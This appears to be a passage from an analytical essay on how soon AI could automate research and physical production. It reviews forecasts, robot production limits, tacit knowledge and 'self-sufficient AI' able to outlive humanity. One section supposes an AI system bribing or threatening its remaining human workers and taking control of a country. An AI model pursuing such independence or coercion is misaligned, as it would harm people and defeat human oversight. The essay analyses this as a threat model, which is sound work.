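The research group Epoch AI got a similar result when it tested six models on tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI ability, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

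Newsroom America attributes the pattern to how developers train models. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers, and training strengthens the kinds of answers that score well. This works for code and mathematics because a program can score the answers. Reinforcement learning is harder to use where success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

### How much faster AI research has become

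In November 2026, METR reported on an investigation inside Anthropic. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the investigators found that the company's models had improved about twice as fast over the previous year as in the year before that. They thought AI was the main reason the faster pace had continued.

Cotra argues that AI must have sped up Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two:

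1. Models improve through more computing power and better software. If only the software side speeds up, it has to improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast for the overall pace to double.
2. Better software takes both researchers and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, software progress is proportional to √(labour × computing power), so researchers have to work 4 to 9 times as fast.
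3. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so by now the figure may be about 10.

Anthropic's staff informally estimated their own speed-up at about 12 times, which is close to Cotra's figure. But people are often poor judges of their own productivity, and METR withheld most of the evidence that its investigators found most informative. The investigators would not have been surprised if overall progress had actually sped up by a factor of 1.3 to 3.

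If Cotra's model is right, something other than thought already limits research. Making researchers ten times faster only doubled the pace, and another tenfold increase with the same computers would speed up software progress by a factor of about 3.2 (√10). The 3.2 figure depends on her assumption that labour and computing power matter equally, which nobody has measured well. It is still a rough guide to how much extra intelligence helps in a field where many experiments take hours. A field whose experiments take years would probably gain less.

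An earlier essay, *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (Cotra, 2026), proposes measuring AI's effect by progress in physical technology. The measure is how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries, materials and robotics would make in each calendar year if AI did all their intellectual work. This would be a better indicator of the power to reshape land than any result in software.

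The Anthropic findings also indicate roughly how close AI research is to parity. If AI has made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, losing AI would slow that progress by about 41%. Parity would then require AI systems to maintain at least 59% of the present pace without human researchers. Nobody has tested whether they could, and the models' poor results on judgement make it doubtful.

### Forecasts of research automation

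The AI Futures Project, which wrote the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, brought its forecasts forward because of METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. "Superhuman" here means roughly that a company would rather keep its AI researchers than have the best human researchers and no AI. This standard is close to parity in Cotra's sense.

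| Forecaster | Milestone | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Ege Erdil | AI more competent than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Redwood Research | Parity in AI research | 30% by the end of 2028; median early 2031 |
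| Redwood Research | Parity in AI production and in conflict | 17% by the end of 2028; median late 2034 |

Kokotajlo belongs to the AI Futures Project, so the first three rows aren't independent. His and Erdil's estimates come from a conversation in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Redwood Research, a safety research group, made its forecasts earlier in the year. It also predicted, in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering), that better programs for coordinating AI agents would make existing models considerably more useful.

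Lifland and colleagues extrapolated several trends, and most of their simple methods give dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. When they kept only the runs of their main model that matched METR's estimate, its median moved to February 2027. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of that model had put the chance of a speed-up this large by November below 4%. A model that missed so badly may be wrong again, though its earlier error was to underestimate how soon the speed-up would come. Their forecast also depends heavily on one report whose evidence is mostly secret.

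The fastest of these forecasts mainly concern work that someone can do at a computer. Redwood's median for parity in production is more than three years after its median for research. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040.

### AI that could outlive humanity

In January 2026, also in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra proposed "self-sufficient AI" as a milestone for the physical side. AI systems would reach it if they could keep making more copies of themselves after every human had died. They would have to repair power stations, mine quartz for silicon, make chips and build the machines that do all this. Eventually they would also need new sources of energy and materials, and ways to cope with the heat and pollution they caused.

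Even AI systems able to do these things might have too few robots to take over in time if people were still building every power station when they died. Cotra doubts that this would delay self-sufficiency by more than a couple of years, because AI companies and their suppliers would make money by automating as fast as they could. She thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten.

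In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee debate this forecast. Lee, the journalist who doubts that simulation can replace experiments, puts the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

Lee bases this mainly on how slowly machines have spread. Six years earlier, he had watched small delivery robots carry lunches around a university and concluded that they would soon be everywhere. They worked, and the technology needed no breakthrough, but they are still uncommon. He suspects that repairs and human help kept profits low. Waymo's driverless taxis also took much longer to spread than their early success suggested, because going from handling 99% of situations to 99.99% was difficult and hard to predict.

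Part of the delay comes from having to learn from failures in public. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss the idea that a self-driving car has to fail in real use before its makers can correct the failures, and that people may not want to be test subjects. A robot in a closed factory would face less of this problem, since its owner can let it fail on spare parts. The slow progress of self-driving taxis may therefore be a poor guide to how quickly mines and chip plants could be automated.

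Cotra expects intelligence to shorten the process. She told 80,000 Hours that AI systems better than any expert at computer work would probably arrive in the early 2030s. They could then direct people to build robots, and within a year or a few years might control enough machines to reproduce their own hardware. She also thinks they might skip robots by inventing tiny self-copying machines, though Lee suspects this would take decades.

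### Hands and touch

Cotra and Lee agree that today's humanoid robots aren't very useful. Cotra thinks the main problem is more likely their software than their bodies. Lee thinks the bodies are also far behind, especially the hands. A robot can dance because the physics of dancing is well understood, but picking something up without crushing it takes exactly the right force.

The palm side of a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors. The neuroscientist Roland Johansson once filmed a woman lighting a match, numbed her fingertips and had her try again. She could still see and move her hand, but the task took her several times as long.

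The roboticist Rodney Brooks has argued that engineers lack the sensors to record what people feel as they handle things. By the account of Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, he concludes that they can't collect the data to train a robot in the same skill. Some engineers reply that robots needn't copy people. Self-driving cars make up for weak vision with laser ranging and radar, and a robot hand could combine pressure sensors with infrared.

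Having a skilled person control a robot remotely is a simple way to test whether it fails because of its body or its software. Surgeons have operated for years through robotic arms that gave them little or no sense of touch, which supports Cotra by showing that a capable mind can do delicate work with limited hardware. But surgical robots are expensive, depend on technicians to maintain them, and work in a clean room on a patient who is lying still, which is very different from repairing a corroded pump in the dark.

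Robots are still slow at much easier work. In Patel's account of the debate with Kokotajlo, Erdil predicts that by the end of 2027 AI systems will control robots well enough to do simple jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. Cotra was encouraged by Google DeepMind videos in which robots coped with small changes to their surroundings, but a video doesn't show how often the robots fail.

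### Numbers and repairs

Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that industry could now make at most about 500,000 humanoid robots a year, roughly 30 times the current output of about 17,000. The limit comes from precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast rotation into slow, strong movement at a joint. New factories usually take 10 to 12 months to build in China and more than two years in most Western countries.

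How long it would take to build enough robots depends heavily on how many robots AI systems would need. Cotra speaks of millions, and Lee of 100 million to a billion. The table starts from 17,000 robots in the first year and is based on the assumption that output then doubles annually. The second column does not account for robots wearing out.

| Robots needed | Time to build them | Yearly output to maintain them if each lasts ten years | Yearly output if each lasts one week |
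|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 8 years | 500,000 | 260 million |
| 100 million | 13 years | 10 million | 5 billion |
| 1 billion | 16 years | 100 million | 52 billion |

Lee guessed that going from a good prototype to that many robots would take 10 to 20 years, which fits the last two rows. So Lee and Cotra disagree more about when production will start to grow than about how fast it can grow. Cotra thinks existing humanoids may be good enough with better software, while Lee thinks nobody has built a good prototype yet.

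The last column shows why Lee worries so much about repairs. A human body can work for decades and heal its own cuts, while he imagines a robot that goes back to the factory every week with a worn elbow motor. If it lasted ten years instead, present reducer capacity would be enough to maintain five million robots. Making a motor last is partly a design problem, so more intelligence would help, but engineers would still need to run the motors for a long time to find out which ones wear out.

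Lee also expects companies to prefer simpler machines. A robot arm bolted to the floor may do 90% of a job cheaply while a person brings it boxes of parts, so the company has little reason to replace the person. This is a good argument about companies seeking profit, but it applies less to a government preparing for war, or to AI systems whose goal was to do without people even at a higher cost.

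### Tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is skill that people have never fully written down. Lee asks Cotra to imagine that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving behind the machines and textbooks. He thinks the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the chip plants, because thousands of specialists in Taiwan each know which settings keep a particular machine working.

American nuclear engineers lost the ability to make Fogbank, a secret material used in some warheads. Production stopped around 1989. About a decade later, the government wanted more, but few of the original workers remained and the records were incomplete. Engineers spent years and tens of millions of dollars trying to make it again. They discovered that modern purification removed an impurity the old process had relied on. The original workers hadn't known the impurity mattered, so even perfect notes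 of what they knew would have left it out.

Cotra replies to Lee that companies will want to train AI on these jobs while people still do them, because demand for chips is growing faster than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can build plants. Cotra also argues that a sufficiently intelligent system could read the textbooks, do the work badly at first and improve by trial and error. Lee accepts that more plants would be profitable, but suspects they are hard to build because newcomers have to be taught the unwritten part of the work.

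Trial and error should work fairly well in a chip plant, since the plant measures every wafer and can discard the bad ones. Experiments did recover the lost knowledge of how to make Fogbank, but they took years. A better chemist might have suspected the impurity sooner. An AI civilisation would also have to solve many such problems at once, before its existing chips wore out.

Automated laboratories can already do some of this work. In 2023, robots at the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, mixed and heated powders for 17 days while software chose the recipes. The team reported that it had made well over half of nearly 60 target materials. Other chemists re-examined the data and concluded that the laboratory had discovered no new materials, because the software had misread many of the X-ray measurements. The robots handled the powders well enough, but the system was weakest at judging the results.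 AI models have improved a lot since then, so better judgement may be the easier thing to add.

### How many people AI still needs

Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people. She would like someone to map the whole supply chain, count the people essential to it, and repeat the count every year.

Cotra and Lee disagree about how quickly the number of people needed could fall. Both imagine AI systems directing unskilled people through cameras and earpieces. Cotra thinks a few thousand people might eventually be enough if millions of robots did the rest. Lee thinks it would take far more, because the awkward jobs are scattered around the world. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of the work, that person has to be in Chile. Other countries need their own people to climb telephone poles.

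An AI system would gain power as it needed fewer people to keep it running, even if it still needed some. Tens of millions of workers could refuse to work, as Indians did under British rule, but a system that needed only a few thousand might bribe or threaten them, or find enough volunteers. AI could therefore take control of a country without becoming self-sufficient, though it could not kill everyone and keep running.

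Lee would expect self-sufficient AI sooner if humanoid robots quickly became numerous, cheap and easy to repair, even with clumsy hands, because engineers could redesign machines to have bigger knobs. Cotra would expect it later if general-purpose robotics stagnated over the next couple of years, or if robots didn't take over more of the work at companies like TSMC.

### From chip plants to terraforming

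In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra argues that reaching the last of her six milestones, supremacy in AI production, would also bring supremacy in "practically any objectively-measurable physical contest", because producing AI takes such varied physical and scientific skills. She means any physical goal that someone could explain to an alien, who could then check whether it had happened. Her examples include mining ore, sending something to space and terraforming a planet.

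A chosen configuration of the Earth's surface would count, because the alien could compare the land with the map. If Cotra is right, people would be "worse than useless" to AI systems trying to create that configuration.

AI systems could be better than any human at arranging a continent's ecosystems and still be unable to do it, because supremacy only compares machines with people. Computers have been far better than people at calculating the weather for decades, yet nobody can forecast whether it will rain on a particular day three months ahead.

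Making chips may also teach little about ecosystems. Chip makers succeed largely by keeping nature out. They filter the air, purify the water and hold the temperature steady, then make the same product many thousands of times and measure it at every stage. An ecologist works outdoors with hundreds of species that eat and infect one another, and can't discard a lake and start again if something goes wrong. Running a mine or power station is closer to an ecologist's work, but the operators mostly just need the surrounding land not to disrupt operations.

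Cotra could reply that AI systems wouldn't need to transfer what they knew about chips to ecology, because they would have mastered chips by being very good at learning anything. That seems right as a comparison with people, since a system that had mastered hundreds of trades would probably learn ecology faster than humans have, and Biosphere 2 showed that humans haven't done very well at it. But even a system that needed a tenth as many trials as a human ecologist would have to wait decades for each forest trial it couldn't skip.

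Production supremacy would therefore be strong evidence that machines could outdo people at the physical work of reshaping land. It would take a separate test on living things, such as the plankton tank experiment, to show that machines could also control the result.

### What would have to change

In the table, "intelligence alone" means better reasoning with today's robots, factories and data.

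| Ability | Present level | Level required | Would intelligence alone supply it? | What would show it had arrived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long projects | About a working week, with 50% success | Months or years, with errors caught and repaired | Largely | AI systems finish year-long projects in real companies without rescue |
| Research judgement | METR found no AI-designed evaluation useful; no model met Epoch's standard for employees | As good as the best researchers at choosing problems and judging results | Probably, if feedback is available | Research continues at more than half speed without human researchers |
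| Hands and touch | Simple jobs, usually slower than a person | Repair of worn and unfamiliar machines | Partly; better control would help, but sensors and data may be missing | A robot repairs a machine it has never seen as fast as a mechanic |
| Robot numbers and durability | About 17,000 humanoids a year | Millions or more, each lasting years | No, though better designs would help | Output doubles every year while repair costs fall |
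| Tacit knowledge | Held largely by specialist workers | Enough to restart a stopped chip plant | Partly; some of it takes experiments | A new chip plant reaches normal output without experienced staff |
| Self-sufficient production | Tens of millions of people needed, by Cotra's guess | None | No; someone has to build and install the machines | The number of people that AI production can't do without falls towards zero |
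| Control of ecosystems | No demonstration on a whole ecosystem | A chosen mixture of species, maintained for decades | Unknown; slow feedback limits learning | AI systems hold plankton tanks, then lakes, to targets set in advance |
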